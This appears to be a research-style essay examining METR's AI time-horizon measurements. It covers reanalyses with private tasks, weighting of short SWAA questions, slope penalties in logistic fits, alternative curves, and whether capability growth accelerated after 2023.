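METR had estimated some human times because no baseliner had completed the task, which raised concerns about their accuracy. For the contributor's own task, METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version and 10 hours for the hard one. These figures came mainly from the hours a playtester reported, and both the playtester and the contributor earned more if the reported hours were higher. Yet removing all tasks with estimated times barely changed the trend, which still reached month-long tasks before 2030, or by 2028 for models since GPT-4o. According to abstractapplic, this is probably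 because most of these tasks were so hard that no model completed them, whatever their exact length.

The other concern was memorisation. Some HCAST problems and solutions are available online, and newer models have had more opportunity to see them in training, which could make progress look faster than it was. To avoid this, abstractapplic kept only the 32 tasks that METR had classed as fully private. This time the projected date for month-long tasks moved to mid-2039, or to mid-2032 based only on models since GPT-4o.

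Megan Kinniment, one of the paper's authors, replied that a delay of about ten years would mean rethinking the tasks and the analysis. But Kinniment suspected that the filter had removed more than the public tasks. METR uses the privacy classes only for HCAST, so by keeping only the "fully private" class, abstractapplic had also dropped RE-Bench and SWAA, even though SWAA is private. Without SWAA, the early models had no horizons, and the series covered two years instead of six.

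Kinniment used a very early METR chart to illustrate how uncertain forecasts from a short series can be. The chart included only HCAST tasks and models released within six months of each other. Extending its trend by just 12 months gave a 95% interval for the time horizon of 30 minutes to two years.

Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, roughly estimated the loss of precision. Reducing the tasks from 170 to 32 should widen the error bars by √(170/32), or 2.3 times, and covering a third of the period should triple the error on the slope, for a combined factor of 6.9. Both factors are approximate. The 170 tasks include SWAA, which adds little information about later models, so 104 is a fairer starting point, and √(104/32) is 1.8. But the shorter series raises the error by 3.5 times for the models in METR's chart. The product is 6.3, close enough to 6.9 that Kwa's conclusion still holds.

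Kwa also ran the analysis with only the private HCAST tasks. The program stopped with an error because, in some of the resampled data, models appeared to do better on longer tasks. When Kwa suppressed the errors and used the trend for 2024 and 2025, the 80% interval for when models would reach month-long tasks ran from early 2026 to mid-2047. With SWAA added back, the doubling time was roughly eight months, close to the paper's seven.

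The contributor accepted this diagnosis. Restoring SWAA and the three early models moved the date from mid-2039 to mid-2030, and the date for models since GPT-4o from mid-2032 to mid-2029. Separately, abstractapplic had defined a month as 730 hours of clock time, while METR uses 167 hours of work. The difference is 2.1 doublings, which adds over a year at METR's doubling time and more if growth is slower. The revised post gives the new dates with the old ones struck out.

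METR was clearly right about the 2039 forecast, which came from a two-year trend measured on 32 tasks. Kwa's interval shows that such data are compatible with almost any forecast, so they could not have confirmed METR's trend either. The reanalysis was evidence that 32 tasks are too few to establish a trend, though before the correction a reader could have taken it as evidence that progress was much slower on private tasks.

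Bringing SWAA back solves the problem of precision, but it doesn't settle whether later models had memorised some of the HCAST tasks, since GPT-2's results on file names are no evidence of that either way. Including the early models does make the trend less sensitive to memorisation. If memorisation had doubled the horizon of every model from GPT-4o to o3, correcting for it would lengthen the doubling time from 188 to 267 days for the nine later models, but only from 207 to 235 days for all 12. Kwa's figure of roughly eight months on private tasks is about what a memorisation effect of this size would produce, but with so few tasks it could easily be due to chance.

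Kwa also defended keeping the early models by arguing that a tenfold error in their horizons is unlikely. This is a strong reply to the 2039 forecast, since even a tenfold error in GPT-2's horizon would not delay the forecast for month-long tasks by a decade. It is less helpful for determining whether the doubling time is six months or eight, because much smaller errors can make that difference.

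METR's March 2026 analysis provides a better test for memorisation. It removed the tasks whose problems and solutions are public but kept SWAA, apart from its one public task. That left 129 HCAST tasks, four times as many as abstractapplic had. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by no more than 5 to 10%. The exception was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, from 12 hours to a little over seven, almost entirely because it had done very well on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

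## What changes when the short tasks are kept but weighted or fitted differently?

In its logistic fit, METR gives a task less weight the larger its family is. Tasks in the same family are similar, so ten tasks from one family provide less information about a model than ten tasks from ten families. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, which gives the whole family a weight of √n. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts four times as much as a family with one task.

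This rule reduces SWAA's influence more than that of the longer suites, because its 66 tasks come from only five families, an average of 13 each. The 97 HCAST tasks come from 46 families, an average of about two, and every RE-Bench task is its own family. If all families within a suite were the same size, the total weights would be:

- SWAA: 5 × √13.2 = 18.2
- HCAST: 46 × √2.1 = 66.8
- RE-Bench: 7 × √1 = 7

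SWAA makes up 39% of the tasks in TH1 but only about 20% of the weight. Unequal family sizes could change that weight by a few percentage points, and other weighting rules would change it much more.

| Weight of each task | Weight of a family of n tasks | SWAA's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n | 39% |
| 1/√n | √n | about 20% |
| 1/n | 1 | 9% |

Kwa and colleagues tried all three rules on a slightly earlier version of their data and found the results largely robust. The results were also largely robust when they reweighted the tasks to mimic an uneven spread of lengths on a log scale. METR found in a March 2026 analysis that dropping the family weights changed horizons by less than 10% for models since GPT-4.

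The weights matter so little because a model's horizon depends mainly on tasks near that horizon. In a logistic fit, a task adds to the precision of the horizon estimate in proportion to its weight times p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. This product is largest at p = 0.5. For o1, a four-second question contributes about a sixtieth as much as a task at its 39-minute horizon, so doubling or halving SWAA's weight has little effect. For GPT-2, changing the weight of the long tasks has little effect, because its curve predicts that it will fail them.

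The weighting rule can still affect GPT-2 by changing how much each of the five SWAA families counts. If three multiple-choice families share 51 questions and two fill-in families share 15, multiple choice has 77% of SWAA's weight when every question counts equally, but 60% when every family does. Suppose GPT-2 got 45% of the multiple-choice questions and 23% of the fill-in questions right, for its actual overall score of 40%. Weighting families equally would lower that score to 36%. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, GPT-2's horizon would drop by about a sixth, and the doubling time would change by three days.

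### Five families are few to resample

METR resamples task families to compute its confidence intervals, and a typical draw contains only about three of the five SWAA families. GPT-2 and GPT-3 succeed only on SWAA tasks, so their intervals depend almost entirely on which SWAA families are drawn.

Resampling also tends to make intervals too narrow when there are few groups. For an average over five equally weighted families, the standard interval for small samples is about 1.6 times as wide as the one from resampling. For 46 families, it is only about 4% wider. METR's method therefore suits HCAST much better than SWAA.

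As a made-up example, suppose GPT-2 scored 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% on the five families. Resampling them gives an interval of about 28 to 52% for its average, while the small-sample formula gives 20 to 60%. For four-second questions, that means a horizon of 1.3 to 4.4 seconds with resampling and 0.8 to 6.4 seconds with the formula. Placing GPT-2 at the ends of these ranges gives the trend a doubling time of 198 to 218 days with resampling and 190 to 226 days with the formula. The formula's range is noticeably wider, but it still supports the conclusion that horizons doubled every six to eight months.

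METR recomputes the family weights for each resample, which an early version of its code failed to do. Kwa and colleagues included the fix for that bug among the repairs on which they compared contractors with maintainers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 each tried the fix five times and failed every time.

### The penalty on steep slopes

Before METR removed the penalty on steep slopes in March 2026, its logistic fit chose the horizon and slope that maximized

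C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. The log-likelihood measures how well a curve matches the model's successes and failures. Statisticians often add a penalty like this to prevent extreme estimates, but this one pulled every slope towards zero, and METR had no reason to expect flat curves. It has since set C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

A flatter curve changes the 50% horizon because of a property of logistic fits. Whatever the slope, the best horizon is the one that satisfies

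Σ w(S − p) = 0

where w is a task's weight, S the model's observed success rate on it and p the predicted one. In other words, the predicted successes must add up to the observed successes. The penalty does not involve the horizon, so this condition holds with or without it.

In a suite with equal numbers of tasks lasting 7.5 minutes, 30 minutes, two hours and eight hours, a strong model might have an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. If a penalty reduces the slope to 0.5, predicted success falls on all tasks shorter than eight hours, and the horizon has to rise to ten hours to restore the predicted total. For a weak model with a 7.5-minute horizon, flattening the curve raises predicted success on all the longer tasks, so the horizon has to fall.

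| Model | 50% horizon at slope 0.6 | 50% horizon at slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 7.5 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Middling | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Strong | 8 hours | 10 hours |

The strong model's 80% horizon falls from 97 minutes to 88. Its 50% horizon gets longer, but the 80% horizon still falls because the flatter curve puts more doublings of task length between the two.

METR found the same pattern in its own data. The penalty lowered the 50% horizons of weak models and raised those of strong ones, which exaggerated growth and made the doubling time too short. It also lowered 80% horizons across all models.

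If the correction left GPT-4's horizon unchanged, cut o3's by 20% (the largest cut METR reported) and cut those of models released in between in proportion to the time since GPT-4's release, the doubling time for the nine later models would rise from 188 to 204 days. For all 12 models, it would rise only from 207 to 214 days. If refitting the three early models without the penalty also raised their horizons by 20%, the doubling time for all 12 would be 221 days, still within METR's original interval.

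### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

The penalty was a mistake, but even without it, the logistic curve can become too flat when a strong model fails tasks that should be easy for it.

A likelihood fit minimizes a total loss to which each failure adds −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance of success. A failure adds 0.69 at the 50% horizon, 4.6 on a task with 99% predicted success, and 6.9 on a task with 99.9% predicted success. A few surprising failures can therefore outweigh many ordinary results.

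Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at each of five task lengths. Four of the lengths come from the previous example, and the model's results on them match a curve with an eight-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. The fifth length is four seconds, and these short questions have a fifth of the total weight, about the same as SWAA's share in TH1.

The curve predicts that the model will fail 0.05% of the four-second questions. If the model fails none, the fit barely changes. If it fails two, each failure adds a penalty of 7.7, for a total of 15.4. A flatter curve predicts a failure rate of 0.17%, which lowers the penalty for this set to 12.9. The flatter curve fits the other four sets less well, but that adds only 1.1, so its total penalty is lower.

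| Four-second questions | Slope | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0.6 | 8 hours | 1 hour 37 minutes |
| 2% failures | 0.49 | about 10 hours | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| 2% failures, slope held at 0.6 | 0.6 | 7 hours 40 minutes | 1 hour 33 minutes |

The model did worse on the easiest questions and no better on any others, yet its 50% horizon rose by two hours. If the slope is held fixed, the two failures on the easiest questions lower the horizon slightly, as expected.

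The same effect explains why Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success. The model's 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to just over two hours. These figures imply that the slope steepened from 0.41 to about 0.64 per doubling, which means much lower predicted failure rates on easy tasks.

| Human time | Predicted failures, actual results | Predicted failures, all tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes |
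|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.4% | 0.025% |
| 1 minute | 2% | 0.3% |
| 4 minutes | 4% | 1% |
| 15 minutes | 9% | 3.5% |

Removing SWAA alone has a much smaller effect because the failures on short HCAST tasks stay in the data, whereas METR's test turned them into successes. An average HCAST task also has about two and a half times the weight of an average SWAA question, which increases the effect of those failures on the fit.

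Opus 4.6 was probably the only model affected this strongly because its horizon was close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, which has none over 30 hours and few over 12. A model with a one-hour horizon has results on many shorter and longer tasks, and its failures on the longer ones limit how flat the fitted curve can be. Opus 4.6 had few results on tasks longer than its horizon, so the easy tasks had more influence on the slope.

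### Curves that tolerate occasional failures

METR tried several ways to make the fit less sensitive to easy tasks. One was to give all models the same slope and fit only a separate horizon for each. This came from testing a penalty that pulled slopes towards their average instead of towards zero. The stronger the pull, the better the curves predicted held-out results, so METR made all the slopes equal.

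Another version multiplies all predicted success rates by 0.995. This reliability ceiling allows for a one-in-200 chance of failing even a trivial task. METR based the number loosely on research into human reliability, which suggests that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100 trivial tasks. With the ceiling, the penalty for a failure is at most 5.3, however easy the task. In the example above, flattening the curve then reduces the penalty for each failure on the four-second questions by only 0.2 instead of 1.3, so these failures should affect the slope much less.

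A third version accounts for the similarity of repeated runs. METR's standard fit treats eight failures on one task as independent, although a single flaw in the question may have caused them all. If a model fails a broken four-second question eight times, the total penalty is 62 under the standard curve in the example and 42 with the ceiling. If the runs also share a success probability that varies in the way METR assumed, the penalty is 14.

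METR also tested curves with other shapes, including the Cauchy curve, which has much thicker tails than the logistic. Where a logistic curve predicts a 0.1% failure rate, a Cauchy curve equally steep at the horizon predicts about 6%. This makes the fit less sensitive to surprising failures, but it predicts far too many failures for modern models on SWAA, where they score 97% or higher. The Cauchy curve would also fit early models badly. For a model with a two-second horizon, it predicts about 5% success on eight-hour tasks, compared with 0.03% under the logistic curve.

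The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines run. Here, a failed task counts as a death at some point during the work. METR credits Gus Hamilton with being the first to fit this curve to its data.

Non-parametric methods assume no formula and follow the data more directly. METR tried a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length, a smooth curve built from local fits (LOESS), and two kinds of curve that can only fall as tasks get longer. These methods need plenty of tasks near the horizon, which makes them a poor choice for GPT-3.5. Its horizon is 36 seconds, so the rolling average there would use only tasks between 18 and 72 seconds long, and METR has very few of those.

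Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. The next table shows four of these methods. METR's later adjustments for errors in human times imply the figures for the last three.

| Curve | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 | 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope for each model | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes |
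| Logistic with reliability ceiling | about 11 hours 10 minutes | about 1 hour 15 minutes |
| Weibull | about 11 hours 10 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | about 8 hours 20 minutes | about 1 hour 35 minutes |

The ceiling has only a small effect, probably because a 0.5% failure rate is too low to explain failures on HCAST tasks of several minutes. The shared slope has a larger effect because Opus 4.6's own slope was unusually flat.

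### Which curve predicts best

To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time. For example, it would fit GPT-5's curve without the hypothesis testing family, then use that curve to predict GPT-5's results on those tasks. Leaving out whole families is a stricter test than leaving out single tasks, because a model's results on one task in a family reveal a lot about its results on the others.

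The shared slope predicted best on both of METR's measures, squared error and log-likelihood. The original logistic fit, the corrected one, the version with a reliability ceiling, Weibull and LOESS were close behind. Nguyen and Fithian divided the families differently and also found that a shared slope did better, beating separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures. This is probably because a slope estimated from a single model's results is too noisy, while pooling the models averages out most of the noise.

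None of these comparisons included the three early models, but a shared slope would probably have little effect on GPT-3. Opus 4.6's figures imply a shared slope of about 0.58 per doubling, close to GPT-3's own slope of about 0.64. The trends at two success rates also support a roughly constant slope. In the first version of the paper, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled every 213 days and 50% horizons every 212 days. If slopes had become steadily flatter or steeper between 2019 and early 2025, these doubling times would have differed more.

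GPT-3.5's horizon is more sensitive to the slope, but it has little effect on the trend line. Doubling that horizon would lengthen the trend's doubling time to 211 days, and halving it would shorten the doubling time to 204 days.

The choice of curve therefore matters mainly for the newest models. Replacing Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon with the 8 hours 20 minutes from the shared slope removes about half a doubling, or ten weeks of progress at the TH1.1 doubling time of 131 days. Errors in the human times may account for part of that difference, since random errors in task length also flatten a curve. When METR adjusted for them, the estimates from the four curves in the table were much closer together, ranging from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes. The shared-slope estimate fell by only 6%, while the others fell by 36 to 39%. METR warns that the size of this adjustment is very uncertain.

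### Partial credit

Changing how METR scores the tasks can affect the trend more than changing the curve. METR normally counts every result as a success or a failure, but Kwa and colleagues also tried giving partial credit on tasks that produce a score. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from 59 minutes to nearly two hours. Partial credit cannot help any model on SWAA tasks, where answers are either right or wrong, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 gain nothing from it on the other tasks.

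If the gain in horizon from partial credit grew steadily from nothing for GPT-4 to a doubling for o3, the doubling time would fall from 207 to 189 days for the 12 models, and from 188 to 151 days for the nine later ones. Kwa and colleagues think partial credit makes better use of the eight-hour research tasks but overstates both recent horizons and the growth rate. Reaching an average score of one half is usually easier than matching human performance half the time, and longer tasks are the most likely to offer partial credit.

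## Was progress slower before 2023, or do the short tasks make it look so?

METR's doubling times get shorter the later the series begins. In January 2026, METR published these estimates for models released up to late 2025:

| Suite | Models since 2019 | Models since 2023 | Models since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH1 | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| TH1.1 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure in the second row still depends on the TH1 horizons of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so both rows rely on the same measurements for the years before 2023. This is probably harmless for GPT-2 and GPT-3, since TH1.1 kept the SWAA questions.

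The totals are identical, but the shape of the trend changed. TH1.1 lowered the horizons of both versions of GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lowering the middle of a series and raising its end can make it more curved without changing the slope of the fitted line. METR did find that a straight line fitted slightly less well than before.

The November 2026 estimate by Kinniment and colleagues, which uses TH1.1 and a newer suite, TH2, is about 3.6 months (110 days). This is a little over half the long-run figure, but no shorter than the January estimates for models since 2024. The 89-day estimate was probably somewhat too short, because METR calculated it before removing the steep-slope penalty, which had exaggerated recent growth.

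Estimates for a single year are even less reliable. In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Five months later, after several strong models had come out, METR's TH1 estimate for 2024 and 2025 together was 109 days, shorter than either of those yearly figures.

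### The rate before GPT-4

GPT-4 came out 1,489 days after GPT-2. On TH1, horizons grew from 2.4 seconds to 5.4 minutes over that time, which is 7.1 doublings, or one every 210 days. Using GPT-4's lower TH1.1 horizon of 3.5 minutes gives 6.5 doublings, or one every 231 days. Either way, the early doubling time is about seven to seven and a half months, which is close to METR's long-run figure and about twice the current one.

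This average conceals a very uneven pace. The next table uses TH1 horizons throughout.

| Period | Days | Doublings | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 | 1,125 | 3.9 | 287 |
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 364 | 3.2 | 115 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 426 | 0.8 | 554 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 338 | 3.4 | 100 |

Each row compares only two models, so the exact rates mean little. But growth was slowest after GPT-4, from March 2023 to May 2024, when the short tasks hardly affect the horizons. It looks even slower in TH1.1, which puts GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-4o at 5 or 6, depending on the software METR used to run GPT-4o. Growth from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about as fast as it is now.

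The measurement also switches from SWAA to HCAST between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If SWAA times are too short or too long relative to HCAST times, all of the error appears in this step. A mismatch of up to threefold in either direction would put the average doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-4 between 5.6 and 8.9 months.

The 287-day doubling time from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 does not have this problem, because any constant factor in the SWAA times cancels. But it depends on GPT-3.5's horizon, which lies in the gap between the suites. If that horizon were 16 seconds, the doubling time would be 411 days, and if it were one minute, 242 days. Correcting GPT-2's score for lucky guesses lowers its horizon to 1.1 seconds and shortens the doubling time from 287 days to 223. All of these figures are well above 110 days.

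### Could horizons have doubled every 3.6 months all along?

Progress before 2023 may only look slower because METR measured the early models on easy questions, which made them look too good. If so, working backwards from GPT-4 gives the horizons those models should have had.

| Model | Measured horizon | From GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes | From GPT-4 at 5.4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds | 21 seconds | 32 seconds |
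| GPT-3 | 8.9 seconds | 0.33 seconds | 0.51 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 2.4 seconds | 0.017 seconds | 0.026 seconds |

GPT-2's horizon would have been about 0.02 seconds, roughly a hundred times shorter than METR measured. No task is that short, so the figure is only meaningful as a prediction of GPT-2's score on questions that take a few seconds. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, a model with a 0.02-second horizon would know the answer to about 1% of four-second questions. If 51 of the 66 SWAA questions are multiple-choice, guessing would raise its score to about 20%, or 13 correct answers. GPT-2 got about 26 right, which is very unlikely to be luck.

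The known errors are also far too small to explain why progress looks slower before 2023, and correcting them would not always make it look faster. Allowing for guessing shortens GPT-2's horizon by a factor of about two, which makes early progress look faster. Allowing for the mismatch between the clocks would probably make it look slower. If that meant halving GPT-4's horizon, the early doubling time would lengthen from 210 to 245 days.

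A larger error that affected all three early models equally would not support the hypothesis either. If SWAA overstated every early model's horizon by a factor of 100, GPT-3.5's true horizon would be about a third of a second. Horizons would then have doubled every 287 days for three years before growing about 600-fold or more in the year before GPT-4. Steady growth at today's rate would instead require errors that shrink over time, from a factor of about 100 for GPT-2 to about 20 for GPT-3 and almost no error for GPT-3.5.

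Progress before 2023 could look slower than it was if human time understates differences in difficulty among very short tasks. If time horizons had doubled every 3.6 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, there would have been 10.3 doublings, but METR measured 3.9. For short tasks to explain the whole gap, each doubling in task length below a minute would have to add as much difficulty for models as 2.6 doublings do among longer tasks.

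The scores provide a rough check on this without using the SWAA times. GPT-2's 40% corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.40/0.60) = −0.41, and GPT-3.5's 95% to ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. That is a gain of 3.35 in 3.1 years, or about 1.1 a year. Models now gain 3.3 doublings a year, which at a slope of 0.6 log-odds per doubling is 2.0 a year. By this measure, early progress was a little over half as fast as current progress.

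To keep up with the current rate, GPT-3.5 would have needed a score of 99.7%, which means no failures on 66 questions. It failed about three. GPT-4 Turbo later answered all of those questions correctly, so none can be unanswerable, though some could be ambiguous. Even if two of the three failures were due to flawed questions, the gain in log-odds would rise to only about 1.5 a year. This check assumes that a given change in log-odds represents the same improvement on single questions as on agent tasks, which is far from certain.

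The long tasks provide stronger evidence against a constant doubling time of 3.6 months. If horizons had doubled at that rate up to o3, whose TH1.1 horizon is 121 minutes, GPT-4 would have had a horizon of about one minute in March 2023. METR measured 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9. That estimate depends little on the short tasks, because GPT-4 ran on HCAST as an agent, and removing SWAA from the fit for such a model changes its horizon by less than 10%. Horizons must therefore have grown more slowly for at least part of the time between GPT-4 and o3.

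Only the short tasks can be used to estimate the rate of progress before GPT-4, and they measure a narrower ability than the later tasks do. GPT-2 could recognise a file that probably holds passwords, but it could not have opened the file, read it and used what it found. GPT-2, GPT-3 and perhaps even GPT-3.5 had almost no measurable ability on agent tasks. Progress on agent tasks may therefore have been close to zero until 2022 and then extremely fast, and tests made of single questions cannot rule this out.

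### One exponential, a break or a curve

On its measurements page, METR defended a single exponential trend by showing that it fitted the horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did. In a linear trend, horizons grow by the same number of minutes each year, and in a hyperbolic trend, they become infinite at a finite date.

The early models are important for rejecting the hyperbola. Its simplest form is h = a/(t₀ − t), where h is the horizon and t₀ is the date at which it becomes infinite. The curve is almost flat long before that date. If t₀ were the start of 2026, horizons would have grown only 1.8-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, but METR measured 15-fold growth. Even if GPT-2's measured horizon were off by a factor of five, a gap would remain. The comparison is much weaker evidence about milder forms of acceleration, which METR's page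 does not discuss.

Newer models have since risen well above the single line. The line through the 12 leading models up to o3 reaches 2 hours 23 minutes in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured about 12 hours for that model. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this estimate is very noisy, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that range is above the line.

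Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and Cotra added a little because recent growth might have been faster. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, half the forecast, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. The long-run trend was a poor guide here because it gives most of its weight to GPT-2 and GPT-3, so it responds slowly to a change in pace.

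A forum post from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, argues that the trend changed in 2024. It estimates that time horizons grew about threefold a year before then and tenfold a year since. The tenfold figure is based on a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which is between the four months for models from 2024 and 2025 and the three months for models from 2025 alone. The post attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of developers' computing budgets and they can no longer expand it so quickly.

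One reader of the post thought the slowdown might have begun. Horizons at 80% success seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly until o3, and then return to their earlier slope at a higher level. That discussion predates METR's March correction, which raised the 80% horizons. The estimate of 3.6 months from November gives no sign of a return to seven months, though an average over a longer period could hide a recent slowdown.

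The early models supply most of the evidence for the first half of this account. Of the models up to o3 on the chart, TH1.1 has only two from before 2024, both versions of GPT-4, and their horizons are practically the same. Without GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, an analyst could say that growth was slow in 2023, but not that it had been threefold a year.

Growth could also have accelerated gradually. One can fit three trends to the logarithms of the TH1 horizons of the 12 models up to o3: a straight line, a line that bends at the start of 2024, and a parabola, whose slope changes at a constant rate. Comparing the fits shows how well the data distinguish gradual acceleration from a sudden break.

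| Trend | Doubling time in February 2019 | Doubling time in April 2025 | Typical error | Prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 207 days | 207 days | factor of 1.4 | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Break in January 2024 | 231 days | 142 days | factor of 1.3 | 3 hours 41 minutes |
| Parabola | 340 days | 153 days | factor of 1.3 | 3 hours 15 minutes |

The last column is a test of the trends on Opus 4.5, which was not used to fit any of them. Its horizon on TH1 was 4 hours 49 minutes, closer to the predictions of both bent trends than to the straight line's. But the 95% interval ran from 1 hour 50 minutes to 21 hours, which only just includes the straight line's prediction and easily includes the other two.

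The break and the parabola fit the 12 models equally well, although they imply quite different things about 2019. Their forecasts are also similar, at 26 and 24 hours for the end of 2026, and differ by a factor of only 1.6 even at the end of 2028. Moss's 2026 argument that METR's data cannot distinguish such trajectories is therefore convincing about the shape of the acceleration.

More precise early horizons would help distinguish the two trends, which differ most before 2023. The errors in those horizons are now as large as the differences between the trends. If GPT-2's horizon is 1.1 seconds and GPT-3's is 6, as the correction for guessing suggests, the parabola's doubling time falls from 234 to 163 days over the period, instead of from 340 to 153. The doubling times for the trend with a break become 202 days before the break and 151 after it. The correction therefore removes much of the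 apparent acceleration up to o3, though it barely affects METR's headline figure.

### Acceleration without the early models

But the evidence for acceleration no longer depends on GPT-2. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted eight kinds of trend to each of four measures of progress. One of these was the TH1.1 horizons, which include no model from before 2023. Epoch AI judged each trend by how well it predicted later results, fitting it to the oldest models, testing it on those released in the following six months, then adding one more model and repeating the test.

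Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. The best trend across the three was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all others. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. For any single measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the analysis could not determine an exact growth rate.

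There is no sign that ordinary language models improved more slowly before 2023 than after it. Eight models on the chart are not reasoning models: the three early ones, the two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A line through their TH1 horizons has a doubling time of 219 days, compared with 259 days when the early models are left out. The four remaining models, o1-preview, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, give a doubling time of 108 days.

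Four models released within seven months cannot establish a trend, even though 108 days happens to match the 3.6 months that METR estimated later. The comparison does suggest that progress was slower before reasoning models appeared in late 2024. The year 2023 marks a boundary mainly because METR's long tasks begin to give usable results with GPT-4.

Epoch AI cautions that the division into two kinds of model is not clear-cut. Developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time, so it is impossible to tell from the date which change caused the acceleration. The three measures that accelerated also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works especially well. The fourth measure, which uses unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts,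 showed no acceleration, but it included just one year of results from before reasoning models.

### Other measurements of the early years

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale without using human times, so it is unaffected by how METR timed people or by the mismatch between SWAA and HCAST. *METR Time Horizons* used the index as a check and found that it, too, began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. For its trend analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to GPT-3.5, in March 2022. This supports a slower pace in 2022 and 2023, but the analysis leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which have two-thirds of the weight in METR's line.

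METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Horizons were doubling every two to six months in science questions, competition mathematics and programming. They doubled about every three months on mock papers for a US mathematics contest, and about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving system. METR found exponential or slightly faster growth in every domain, with no clear slowdown in any.

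Evidence from other benchmarks supports the recent growth rate more than the early one. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the earliest result was from Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model. The human times were also much rougher than those for SWAA. METR had no individual timings for the mathematics contest, so it estimated the time per question from the length of the exam. For MATH, another set of competition problems, one METR researcher timed himself with an app he built.

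The estimates also depend partly on METR's own suite. Many benchmarks have only a published overall score, which is not enough to estimate both a horizon and a slope, so METR assumed a slope of 0.6 for them, the average from its original tasks, including SWAA. The comparison did correct for guessing on multiple-choice questions, which the original analysis had not done.

METR listed MNIST and ImageNet, two classic image recognition tests, as possible ways to establish a longer trend. People can name a handwritten digit or an object in a photograph within seconds, so these tasks are similar in length to those in SWAA. They could show whether short horizons grew at a similar pace in another field, but not whether GPT-2's estimated horizon is right, because GPT-2 cannot process images.

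Researchers could still test GPT-2 itself on LAMBADA, one of the older benchmarks that METR did not use because they do not test software skills. The resulting horizon might differ from METR's just because LAMBADA tests a different skill. But the back-projection gives a horizon of 0.02 seconds, and even a fairly imprecise test could distinguish that from two seconds.
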